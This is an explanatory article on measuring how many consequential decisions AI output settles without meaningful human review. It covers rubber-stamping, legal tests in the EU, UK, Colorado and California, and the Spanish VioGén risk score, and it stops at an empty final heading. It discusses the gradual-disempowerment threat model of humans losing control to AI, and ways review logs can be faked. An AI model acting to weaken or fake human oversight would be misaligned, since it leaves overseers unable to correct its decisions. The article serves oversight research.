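# Measuring the Share of Consequential Decisions Delegated to AI Without Meaningful Human Review

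## What is the share being measured, and who asked for it?

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend, and sometimes to carry out, decisions that matter a good deal to the people affected, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, whether a bank makes a loan, or which of several hundred applicants an employer interviews. Many require a person's approval to make the decision official. The delegated share is the proportion of important decisions that AI output settles without any person properly checking it. Neither the numerator (the decisions that nobody really reviewed) nor the denominator (all the decisions important enough to count) is easy to define.

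Suppose a woman applies for a disability allowance. Software reads her file, scores the claim below the threshold and drafts a refusal, and an official signs it. If the official read the medical reports, weighed them and came to the same view as the software, he made the decision. If he had eighty files to clear before lunch and opened hers for ten seconds, the software's score determined the outcome. The agency's records may look identical in both cases.

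These terms help keep the two versions apart. A *consequential decision* is one that has legal, financial, physical or similarly serious effects on people, or that is hard to reverse. *Delegation* means letting an AI system's output settle such a decision, whether or not a person formally approves it. A *sign-off* is a recorded human approval, however much attention went into it. *Meaningful review* requires a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them. The hurried official gave a sign-off without meaningful review, which is usually called rubber-stamping. Even a reviewer with the whole file and plenty of time can do the same because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine misses. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for mixed teams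 of researchers and AI systems, adds that a person who gives a ceremonial approval may be blamed for an outcome he could not meaningfully control.

US federal agencies face the same question about job applicants. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which guides hiring across the US government, told agencies to look beyond the signature to what actually justified a decision. An official who reads the application and reasons from it has made the decision. If the official's written reasons merely restate the software's, the agency must treat the software's output as a principal basis for the outcome. The test is sensible, but it relies on the documented record, and an official can write a paragraph that sounds independent without having opened the file. OPM also wrote the memorandum to encourage adoption,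 and its opening lines warn agencies about the consequences of failing to use AI.

### Formal and real authority

A person can approve each automated decision before it takes effect (a human in the loop), watch the system act and step in when something looks wrong (a human on the loop), or have no part in the decision. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, an overview of US legislation, warned that businesses can reassure the public that a human is involved while pushing workers into the monitoring role. That shift matters because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, allowing a system to act directly removes a chance to review the action beforehand. An organisation also cannot classify a whole system under one arrangement, because authority is granted for particular actions. The same software may be allowed to pay a claim but only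 to propose a refusal, and have no authority over appeals.

These labels describe a person's position in the decision process but leave open whether that position gives him any control. Economists described this gap well before AI could draft decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

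Their model has a superior and a subordinate who face several possible projects. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is bad enough to make a blind pick unwise. The subordinate learns the true payoffs with probability $e$ and the superior with probability $E$, and each pays more for a better chance of knowing. A superior who has learned the payoffs picks her favourite project and earns $B$. A superior who has learned nothing does best to accept the subordinate's proposal. He will have proposed the project he likes, which earns her only $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ (above 0 and at most 1) measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

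$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

where $g(E)$ is the cost of her attention. The middle term is the rubber stamp. With probability $(1-E)e$ the subordinate in effect makes the choice, although nobody has ever given him the right to.

Now give the superior $m$ subordinates, and let the cost depend on the total attention she hands out. She goes on investigating until a little more attention costs as much as it earns:

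$$(1-\alpha e)B = g'(mE)$$

The left-hand side is her gain from knowing the payoffs before she signs, and $m$ does not appear in it. So if the subordinates behave as before, her total attention $mE$ stays the same however many of them there are, and each of ten subordinates gets a tenth of the attention a single one would. In the model, though, a subordinate whom she seldom overrules works harder on his proposals, so $e$ rises and she gains even less from checking him. The overloaded superior ends up approving many projects she would have turned down had she looked, because signing is her best move given how little she knows about each one. Aghion and Tirole add that urgency has the same effect, since it leaves her no time to investigate.

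When an AI system takes the subordinate's place, the quality of the proposals may matter more than the headcount. If signing unread already gives the reviewer 95% of the best attainable payoff ($\alpha e = 0.95$), then reading the file is worth 5% of $B$. If signing unread gives her half, reading is worth ten times as much. A reviewer with a light workload and a reliable system may therefore stop reading too. Her behaviour depends on how good she *believes* the system to be, so she will defer to an overrated system as much as to an excellent one. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) similarly concludes that systems can acquire informal authority from perceived competence, without anyone formally granting it.

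One part of Aghion and Tirole's model does not carry over well to AI. They found that a firm always gains from overloading its superiors somewhat, because subordinates with a freer hand show more initiative. Software does not lose initiative when a reviewer overrules it, so that benefit mostly disappears, leaving the saving on reviewers' salaries. Their superior also differs from a reviewer with automation bias, although both leave the same signature in the file. The superior knows she is uninformed and accepts the proposal as the better bet, while the biased reviewer has contrary evidence in front of him and follows the machine anyway.

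The model also covers monitoring, where the subordinate starts projects without asking and the superior can stop one afterwards at a cost $c$. She will do so only if she gains more than $c$ by stopping it, so every smaller mistake stands. A monitored system therefore has full delegation over these smaller mistakes, and an organisation that counts every monitored decision as overseen by a human will overlook them.

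### Which decisions belong in the denominator

Legislators have already settled which decisions matter enough to regulate, so their laws are the obvious place to look for a denominator. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, but it doesn't list them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead names "high-risk" areas of use in an annex.

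US federal agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum with its own category of "high-impact" AI. The newest of these definitions is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the bill replaced the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it. Businesses must comply with rules from California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, by the same date. Faegre Drinker's summary, *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, lists the decisions these rules cover, and Bloomberg Government's summary, *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*,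 also gives their test of human involvement.

| Rule | What has to be at stake | What part the machine has to play |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effects on a person | The decision rests solely on automated processing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk annex | Biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, courts and elections | The system's intended use falls in a listed area, with exceptions such as narrow procedural tasks |
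| US federal agencies (OMB) | Civil rights and privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit or jobs; government services; health and safety; infrastructure; strategic assets | The output is a principal basis for the decision |
| Colorado (Colorado General Assembly) | Education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, essential government services | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
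| California (Bloomberg Government) | Finance, housing, education, employment or contract work, health care | The technology replaces human decision-making, with no real human involvement |

The middle column shows broad agreement, with some gaps. Insurance and public benefits are on Colorado's list and absent from California's. The right-hand column is where the rules part company. Take a bank whose software scores a loan application, and a loan officer who considers the score along with the rest of the file and then decides. Under Colorado's rule that decision counts, because scoring is among the listed ways of affecting an outcome. Under California's it does not, provided that the officer understands the score and has the power to depart from it. (What a reviewer has to do before the law treats the review as real is a large subject of its own.)

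No statute's definition can serve as the denominator unchanged. Each rule combines a test of a decision's stakes with a test of the machine's role, and only the first test is useful here. California's rule excludes decisions with real human involvement, so counting only the decisions it regulates would put the delegated share at 100%. A denominator based on Colorado's rule would leave out loan and hiring decisions that people make without software, so the share could not show AI displacing those people. The denominator has to include all decisions with serious effects, whether people, software or both made them.

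Another problem is that the rules do not single out AI. CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, the California agency's replies to public comments, explains that the requirements apply to any technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an old scoring formula may count as much as a language model. Colorado's legislators, meanwhile, excluded advertising, search, content moderation and fraud-prevention technologies, so a bank that freezes a customer's account on a fraud alert may well fall outside the statute, even if the customer badly needs the money.

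The largest omission arises because most of these rules protect individual consumers, workers or claimants. None of them covers a company's decision to close a factory or buy a competitor, though OMB's category and the AI Act do extend to infrastructure. The AI Act also exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes. Someone could start from the legal lists to find out whether AI runs a hospital's billing, but would have to write a new list to find out whether it runs the company that owns the hospital.

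### A case, a command or a policy

Even with an agreed list, the answer depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a public employer receives 10,000 applications. An AI system drafts the selection criteria, and a hiring panel studies and adopts them. The system then applies the criteria, rejects 9,000 applicants and passes the other 1,000 files to officials, who read each one carefully. For each application, the system also issues about twelve commands to other programs, known as tool calls, to do things like open a document or look up a record.

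The share of decisions that AI output settled without meaningful review depends on what counts as a decision. If the decision is the policy, the share is zero, because the panel made it. The share is also zero if one counts the files that officials signed. Counted by applicant, it is 90%. Counted by tool call, it is 100%, because nobody looked at any of the 120,000 commands individually. All four figures are calculated correctly, so an employer who wanted to look careful could easily report zero.

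The applicant seems the best default unit to count, because a wrong decision harms a person. Tool calls should be counted separately where a single command, such as one that wires money or deletes records, can do lasting damage. Policies should be counted too, since a bad criterion repeats its error in every case it governs. OPM recognised this for AI-drafted job analyses and crediting plans (the schemes agencies use to score candidates). An agency must treat the drafting itself as high-impact AI unless it checks the draft against the actual duties of the job and documents the check before using the draft. Otherwise, an official who scores a candidate correctly may be applying a rule that no person has examined.

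Some of the policy may come from outside the organisation. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examined the values that vendors train into commercial language models. The study gave twenty two-way management choices to four models, including an open model in versions from before and after that training. It varied the context to see whether the models would change their recommendations when circumstances gave a legitimate reason. The trained version of the open model was substantially less able to do so, and the leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Park calls the result stacked delegation: the firm delegates judgement to a system whose limits a vendor has set. The study used scenarios rather than real business decisions, so it doesn't show how often this rigidity changes what a firm does. It suggests, though, that a vendor's update could shift thousands of recommendations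 without anyone at the firm signing off.

The 9,000 applicants whom nobody saw were refused as finally as any whom an official rejected, but a log that starts when a file reaches an official's desk leaves them out. An employer could truthfully report that a person reviewed every recommendation it received. Ranking can have the same effect without rejecting anyone, since an applicant in 900th place has no chance if officials read only the top fifty. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate chooses which payoffs to report. Park draws the same lesson for AI, that a system that decides which options managers see can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

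Regulators partly recognize the problem. OPM presumes that screening résumés against minimum qualifications is high-impact and asks agencies to take particular care with results that would remove an applicant from consideration. The Colorado General Assembly excluded administrative routing and customer service triage, but only where they do not materially influence eligibility or selection. A filter that removes people from a hiring pool does influence selection. A company that calls its filter "triage" may persuade itself otherwise, so a fair count has to begin when applications come in.

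### Where the proposal came from

The idea of tracking such a share comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argued that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI systems take over those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no system rebels or malfunctions. Competition encourages this, because a company that insists on strict human oversight will tend to lose to one that does not. On their account, the change is hard to notice because the economy could look healthy throughout, with output growing quickly and people perhaps even getting richer while their part in economic decisions shrank.

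Ordinary statistics would then miss the change, so Kulveit and colleagues suggested new ones. For the economy, they proposed measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also proposed tracking human control over economic decisions, using measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. For politics, their proposals included tracking the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy formation and security services.

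The paper mentions the two corporate measures in part of one sentence and does not define them. To calculate a share of "major" decisions, someone must first decide which decisions count, and the legal lists are of little help because they cover only decisions about individuals. "Primarily" depends on who has real authority over a decision. "Unsupervised" could mean that nobody approved a payment, or that nobody approved the budget from which an AI system made it. Spending is still the easier of the two to measure, because payments leave records and their amounts roughly indicate the stakes. A count of decisions treats a merger and a stationery order alike unless they are weighted. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that companies already leave some choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics to algorithms, so a share above zero is no cause for alarm in itself. They also say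 that distinguishing AI that helps people decide from AI that displaces them is an open problem.

The proposal comes from the fear of a *point of no return*, after which people can no longer regain control over AI systems, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues believe that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible. Companies and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, so fewer people remain who could take the work back. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to voters, and so do the institutions that might have corrected them. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the cost $c$ of overruling a decision keeps rising. Once it exceeds the most that the superior could gain by stepping in, she never steps in again, though she still has the right to. The change is hard to see because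 she was already overruling very little. This argument rests on incentives, and nobody has observed the process across a whole society. It explains why someone would want to count delegated decisions early, while $c$ is still low, but it is far from obvious that the count would rise soon enough to serve as a warning.

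## When does human review count as meaningful?

Counting decisions made without meaningful human review requires a rule for distinguishing real review from a mere sign-off. Courts and regulators have had to write such rules because a company can often avoid the law on automated decisions by showing that a person took part. Their loosest test is based on how heavily people rely on the software. The most detailed, which Colorado adopted in November 2026, covers what else the reviewer looked at, how much time they had and whether they were free to disagree.

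### From reliance to involvement

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered reliance in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency outlined its method, withheld the details as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. On that view, Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, did not apply to SCHUFA.

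The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The judges also saw a gap in protection if the score did not count as a decision, because the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen and the agency would not have to explain it.

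The ruling changes where to look for delegated decisions. The bank's files contain a loan officer's signature, but under the Court's reasoning the decision may already have been made at a scoring agency where nobody considered the applicant. The Court set no numerical threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. A bank that follows the score 99 times in 100 presumably draws strongly on it, but a careful officer would also agree with a very accurate score most of the time.

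Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define the phrase, but it told organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics) and allowed ministers to add detail by regulation. *Meaningful human involvement*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says the critical question is whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count as meaningful involvement. Most employers the ICO examined thought they met this standard, but the evidence it saw suggested they did not.

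The timing in the ICO's test affects the count. If a claimant wins an appeal three months after an automated refusal, a person has corrected the decision, but nobody had reviewed it when it took effect, and she went three months without the money.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules are more specific than the British wording, but they mostly concern what an overseer must be *able* to do. A system with a clear override button meets the override requirement even if nobody ever presses it. One requirement, for remote biometric identification such as matching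 faces in a crowd to a watchlist, would leave a clear record in a log. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

A system can still be high-risk when there is a person at the end of the process. The European Commission gives the example of software that scores applicants' answers and ranks them to determine who gets an interview. It classes the software as high-risk because the ranking will materially influence the decision.

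### Colorado's presumption

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), rejects organisations' common assumption that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Some researchers call this quasi-automation. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were operating alone. It offers this as practical advice, not as a legal interpretation.

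Colorado has written a related presumption into law. Under Senate Bill 26-189, an AI output counts if it is more than a trivial factor in the outcome. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that employers are not exempt merely because a person reviews every output. But the statute does not explain how to tell whether a score that a manager saw was a trivial factor in her decision.

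Colorado's Department of Law, led by the attorney general, revised its answer twice in three months. Its August proposal offered two alternative standards. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, both presumed in certain circumstances that the tool had influenced the decision, and both let the company rebut that presumption. They differed mainly in how hard it would be to rebut. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains that under the department's new draft, published in October, the presumption applied when a decision-maker saw the tool's score and made a decision that matched it.

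The department adopted its rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes from the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that an output materially influenced a hiring decision if the output ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". In the passages Staney quotes, the decision no longer has to match the score. In *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), the law firm Barnes & Thornburg similarly takes the view that a tool may have influenced a decision if the person deciding reviewed its output, or if the tool narrowed the information she considered.

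In Rule 6.3's worked example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score. She can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review, but she cannot if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list. The evidence must show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, and had the time reasonably necessary to do so, the authority to conduct her own review and expertise in the subject. A record of having decided against the output also helps.

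Nobody knows yet what evidence will satisfy Colorado. The rules become final 20 days after publication. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) adds that a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the statute until 14 days after a federal judge rules on xAI's challenge. As of late November, xAI had not yet filed its motion.

Industry groups opposed the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) told the department on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the October draft went beyond the statute, and urged it to narrow the presumption. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had asked for the opposite presumption, that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law as long as a person keeps full authority over the decision. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking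 Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at the October hearing disagreed most about cases where the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result.

The objectors are right that a reviewer's agreement with the AI proves little. But CCIA's alternative would rest on formal authority, and an official who hurriedly signs eighty refusals in a morning has full formal authority. The employer also keeps the records, so it can show what happened more easily than a rejected applicant can.

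As a counting rule, though, the presumption measures influence, which is broader than delegation. A manager who reads every application and is rightly persuaded by the score still makes the decision herself, so counting all decisions covered by Colorado's law would overstate the delegated share. The count could also miss some delegation, because the statute excludes tools that only summarise, organise, draft or route information for human review, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner note. A summary that omits a crucial hospital letter can determine the outcome of a disability claim without producing any score. Barnes & Thornburg's account of the rules, however, includes outputs that "filter, organize, or narrow" information, so it is unclear whether the law would cover such a summary.

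Colorado has a second, stricter test for human reviews that people request after an adverse decision. Staney reports that the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in it. This is the strongest independence requirement in any of these laws, but companies owe such a review only where it is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the factors, including the cost of the review and the availability of qualified staff. A company must support a refusal with specific evidence. These refusals would be worth counting, since each one identifies a decision that the company considered commercially unreasonable for a person to review.

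### Control without a reviewer

All these tests check for a person near the decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the debate over autonomous weapons and proposes two conditions for people to control what a machine does. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, *tracing*, is met if the outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and appreciates his own moral responsibility for its effects. The paper adapts both conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if it comes from a process in him that responds to reasons and that he has made his own.

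The agency pays a disability allowance because some people cannot wash or walk unaided. If a new hospital letter shows that the woman claiming it cannot, the outcome should change for that reason. If the software scores her mainly on how often she has claimed before, the letter makes no difference and tracking fails, however long the official spends reviewing the score. Tracing also fails if the only person named in the file is an official who doesn't know how the software weighs evidence.

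On this account, a benefits system could be under meaningful human control even if nobody reads individual claims, provided that it responds to the right facts and that an official knows its limits and answers for its results. A count of unreviewed decisions would still put all those claims in the delegated share. A high share is therefore compatible with people being in charge, at least as long as someone understands the system well enough to change it.

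The account is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A finance ministry may want the software to cut spending, while legislators wanted the allowance to reach everyone who qualifies. Software that responds to the ministry's reasons is still tracking somebody's reasons, and whose reasons should count is a political question. Ordinary records also contain little evidence of tracking. To observe it, an auditor would have to change a fact in a copy of the file, run the case again and see whether the result was different.

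### Five conditions and their traces

Together, the legal tests cover the reviewer's information, time, competence, authority and independence from the AI's account of the case. An organisation could collect all the log entries in the table below, though no regulator has prescribed them and each can be misleading.

| Condition | What would show it | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Which documents the reviewer opened, compared with the documents on which the case turned | Opening every document without reading any, or letting a script open them |
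| Time | Minutes of activity between opening the case and signing, compared with the time a careful colleague needs for a similar case | Leaving the file open during lunch |
| Competence | Whether the reviewer can explain a past decision, and the tool's known weaknesses, to an auditor who picks the case | Certificates from a training course that staff click through, or coaching before the audit |
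| Authority | Whether rejections of the AI's recommendation took effect without a manager's permission, and what happened afterwards to the people who made them | A written power to override that managers punish people for using, or a few token overrides each month |
| Independence from the AI's account | The reviewer's own provisional view, entered before the system reveals its recommendation | A placeholder entry, or notes that another AI system wrote |

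Review time is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread. An official can properly reject an unsigned application in ten seconds, while a contested medical claim may take an hour to review. A single time threshold would misclassify the quick rejection as a rubber stamp and a ten-minute glance at the medical claim as meaningful review, so review times have to be compared among similar cases.

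A job description can give reviewers authority to overrule a system, but it is hard to tell whether they have that authority in practice. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even reviewers who do have the power may hesitate to use it, because overruling a recommendation that later proves correct is a visible mistake. A log with no overrides might therefore mean that the system is very good or that reviewers are afraid to overrule it, and an auditor would need to talk to them to find out which.

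Having reviewers record a provisional view before seeing the AI's output probably produces the evidence of meaningful review that is hardest to fake at scale. But it takes a lot of time, because reviewers have to work through the whole case themselves, which is the work the organisation bought the software to avoid. An organisation could instead require it for a random sample, say one case in twenty, without telling reviewers in advance which cases are included, or they will save their effort for those cases. It also has to give reviewers the original documents, since a view formed from the AI's own summary is hardly independent of the AI.

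### Conditions and results

A reviewer can meet all five conditions and still approve every wrong recommendation because of automation bias. The EDPS avoids this problem by defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, likewise judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to do so. An overseer can take over when the system fails, detect its errors and decide whether to override them, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone.

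Defining meaningful review by its results can exclude reviewers who have real control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gets 98 of 100 cases right, and the reviewer catches both errors but wrongly overturns three correct recommendations. She has made the decisions slightly worse, so her oversight was not meaningful under the EDPS's definition, even though she plainly had control and the software decided nothing on its own. A claimant should care whether she improves the outcome, but someone worried that people are losing the ability to overrule AI should care more that she can and does overrule it. Results also have to be judged over many cases, because a single correct approval doesn't show whether the reviewer would have stopped a wrong one.

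The conditions can be checked case by case, and a missing condition is more informative than a present one. Suppose a log covers 10,000 AI recommendations that officials approved. In 1,800 cases, the official signed faster than anyone could have read the file. In 900, the official never opened the document on which the case turned, and 500 cases fall into both groups. That makes 2,200 approvals without meaningful review, so the delegated share of these decisions is at least 22%. It could be as high as 100%, because the log doesn't show whether the other 7,800 approvals were careful or careless. Even the 22% minimum depends on accurate records, since an official who read the document on paper would wrongly count as having ignored it. Narrowing the range requires testing whether reviewers stop errors.

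Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, goes further and argues that requiring human oversight does harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, so the requirement gives agencies and the public a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, then blame that official when things go wrong. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control. Green would make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win approval through democratic public review before adopting it.

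His evidence is strongest against oversight that agencies never tested, so it doesn't show that no arrangement could work. Gaube and colleagues argue that success depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can spot them and whether they can intervene effectively. In their framework, other people also look for patterns across many decisions and can have the system redesigned or retrained, which would catch a fault that no single file reveals. If the requirement for a human reviewer were dropped, claimants would also lose the chance to argue with a person who has to give reasons.

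Colorado's presumption addresses part of the complaint, because an employer can no longer avoid the law just by naming a human decision-maker. But companies that need evidence of time and independent review may buy software that produces it, and a full log can reassure people as falsely as a signature did. Green's argument also applies to a published delegated share. An agency that reported 22% based on its logs, without saying "at least", would give the public the same false reassurance.

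## What do approval and override rates show?

Most organisations that have people review AI recommendations already know how often the reviewers agree. The approval rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, and the override rate is the share they change or reject. If officials in a benefits office accept 955 of 1,000 recommendations, the approval rate is 95.5% and the override rate is 4.5%. These rates could mean that the software is nearly always right, or that few officials are checking its recommendations.

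The override rate $o$ depends on three other quantities:

$$o = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

Here $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ is the catch rate, or the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop, and $f$ is the share of right recommendations that reviewers override by mistake. The first term counts errors caught, and the second counts right recommendations overridden. The log records only $o$, so very different offices can have the same override rate. In the invented example below, each office handles 1,000 cases and overrides 45 of them.

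| | AI errors | Errors caught | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0 | 5 |
| Office B | 250 | 45 (18%) | 0 | 205 |
| Office C | 50 | 0 | 45 | 95 |

Office A has good software and careful reviewers. Office B has poor software, and its reviewers miss 82% of the errors. Office C's reviewers catch no errors and make the results worse than they would be without review, yet their log also contains 45 overrides that a manager could show to an inspector.

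Reviewers cannot have caught more errors than they made overrides, so the share of errors they caught, $c$, is at most $o/e$, the override rate divided by the software's error rate. If a separate check finds that the software errs in 20% of cases, reviewers who override 4.5% catch at most 22.5% of the errors. Without an outside estimate of $e$, though, the approval rate is almost no help in judging how well people are checking.

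### The Spanish risk score

One of the best-known approval rates in government comes from the Spanish police. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer enters the details into VioGén, a system the interior ministry introduced in 2007 that covers Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The software adds up weighted answers to a questionnaire and assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets, from follow-up calls to 24-hour surveillance. VioGén uses a fixed formula with no machine learning, so its approval rate is evidence of how officials treat a score, but not of how good newer AI systems are.

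*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, a figure it took from a 2014 thesis by Zurita Bayona. The ministry's own book on VioGén, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), credits a Jorge Zurita Bayona, apparently the same person, as a collaborator. The figure therefore seems to come from someone close to the system, and it describes a version that the ministry has since revised more than once. A 2024 New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, also put acceptance at about 95%. It attributed the figure to officials, who may have been repeating the older number.

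Eticas also describes the figure in two ways, as 95% of cases and as 95% of officers. The first could mean that every officer changes one score in twenty, and the second that nearly all officers never change a score while a few change many. Both patterns could produce the same average across the police force.

Officers can raise a VioGén score but cannot lower it. This rule sensibly errs towards protecting the woman, but it makes the approval rate harder to interpret. An officer who thinks a "high" score exaggerates the danger has to keep it, and the log records this as an approval. The catch rate for scores that are too high is therefore zero, however carefully officers read the files.

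The rate may also leave out some human judgement. The officer decides how to turn a woman's account into yes-or-no answers, so he influences the score before he sees it. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the ministry's current rules, lets him complete the initial form as many times as necessary within 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the police report. This is meant to let officers fill in missing information, but an officer who disagreed with a score could also change his answers until he got a different one, and the final record would show no override.

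Later harm to the women is a better, though imperfect, test of the scores. According to the New York Times investigation, about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. Those two levels made up 83% of the 92,000 active cases. Very roughly, then, 7 to 12 in every 100 cases had a negligible or low score and further reported harm, while officers raised about 5 scores in every 100. Even if officers had raised only the scores of women who were later harmed, they would have missed some of them.

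That comparison does not give the software's error rate. The two sets of figures may cover different periods, and a low score is only a forecast. If 14% of low-risk women suffer further harm, that may be exactly the rate a low score should indicate. A single attack does not prove that the score was wrong, just as rain does not prove that a forecast of a 20% chance of rain was wrong. To estimate $e$ for a forecasting tool, an auditor could ask whether a well-trained assessor with the same evidence and enough time would have chosen a different risk level.

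The killings raise the same difficulty. By 2024, partners or former partners had killed 247 women whom VioGén had assessed, about 0.03% of the 814,000 victims reported since 2007. The newspaper found risk scores for 98 of these women in judicial reports, and 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk, the two levels that get the least protection. The ministry objected that some killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner had committed others. The scores were still somewhat informative, because figures in the Eticas audit put 87% to 94% of active cases at those two levels from 2015 to 2021, compared with 56% of the women in the judicial reports.

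One approval can also affect several decisions. In 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband punched and choked her. A judge then refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. The police log would contain one accepted score, although that score also influenced the court's decision.

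The rules that took effect on 30 June 2025 removed the lowest risk level, "no appreciable risk". The ministry explained that the label was inappropriate because serious attacks sometimes followed. Four levels remain, from low to extreme, and officers must still accept or raise the score. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that they must also enter more information. Removing the lowest level could raise the approval rate even if officers behave as before. An officer who raised a woman's score from no appreciable risk to low used to record an override, but now the software rates her low and the officer records an approval.

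The Ministerio del Interior insists that officers make the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. Officers do have formal authority, at least to raise the score, but their real authority depends partly on their workload. According to a police union, a single officer is responsible for more than 100 women in some places, and Eticas cites a suggestion that officers relied on the score more heavily when the pandemic increased their work.

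### When disagreeing costs more

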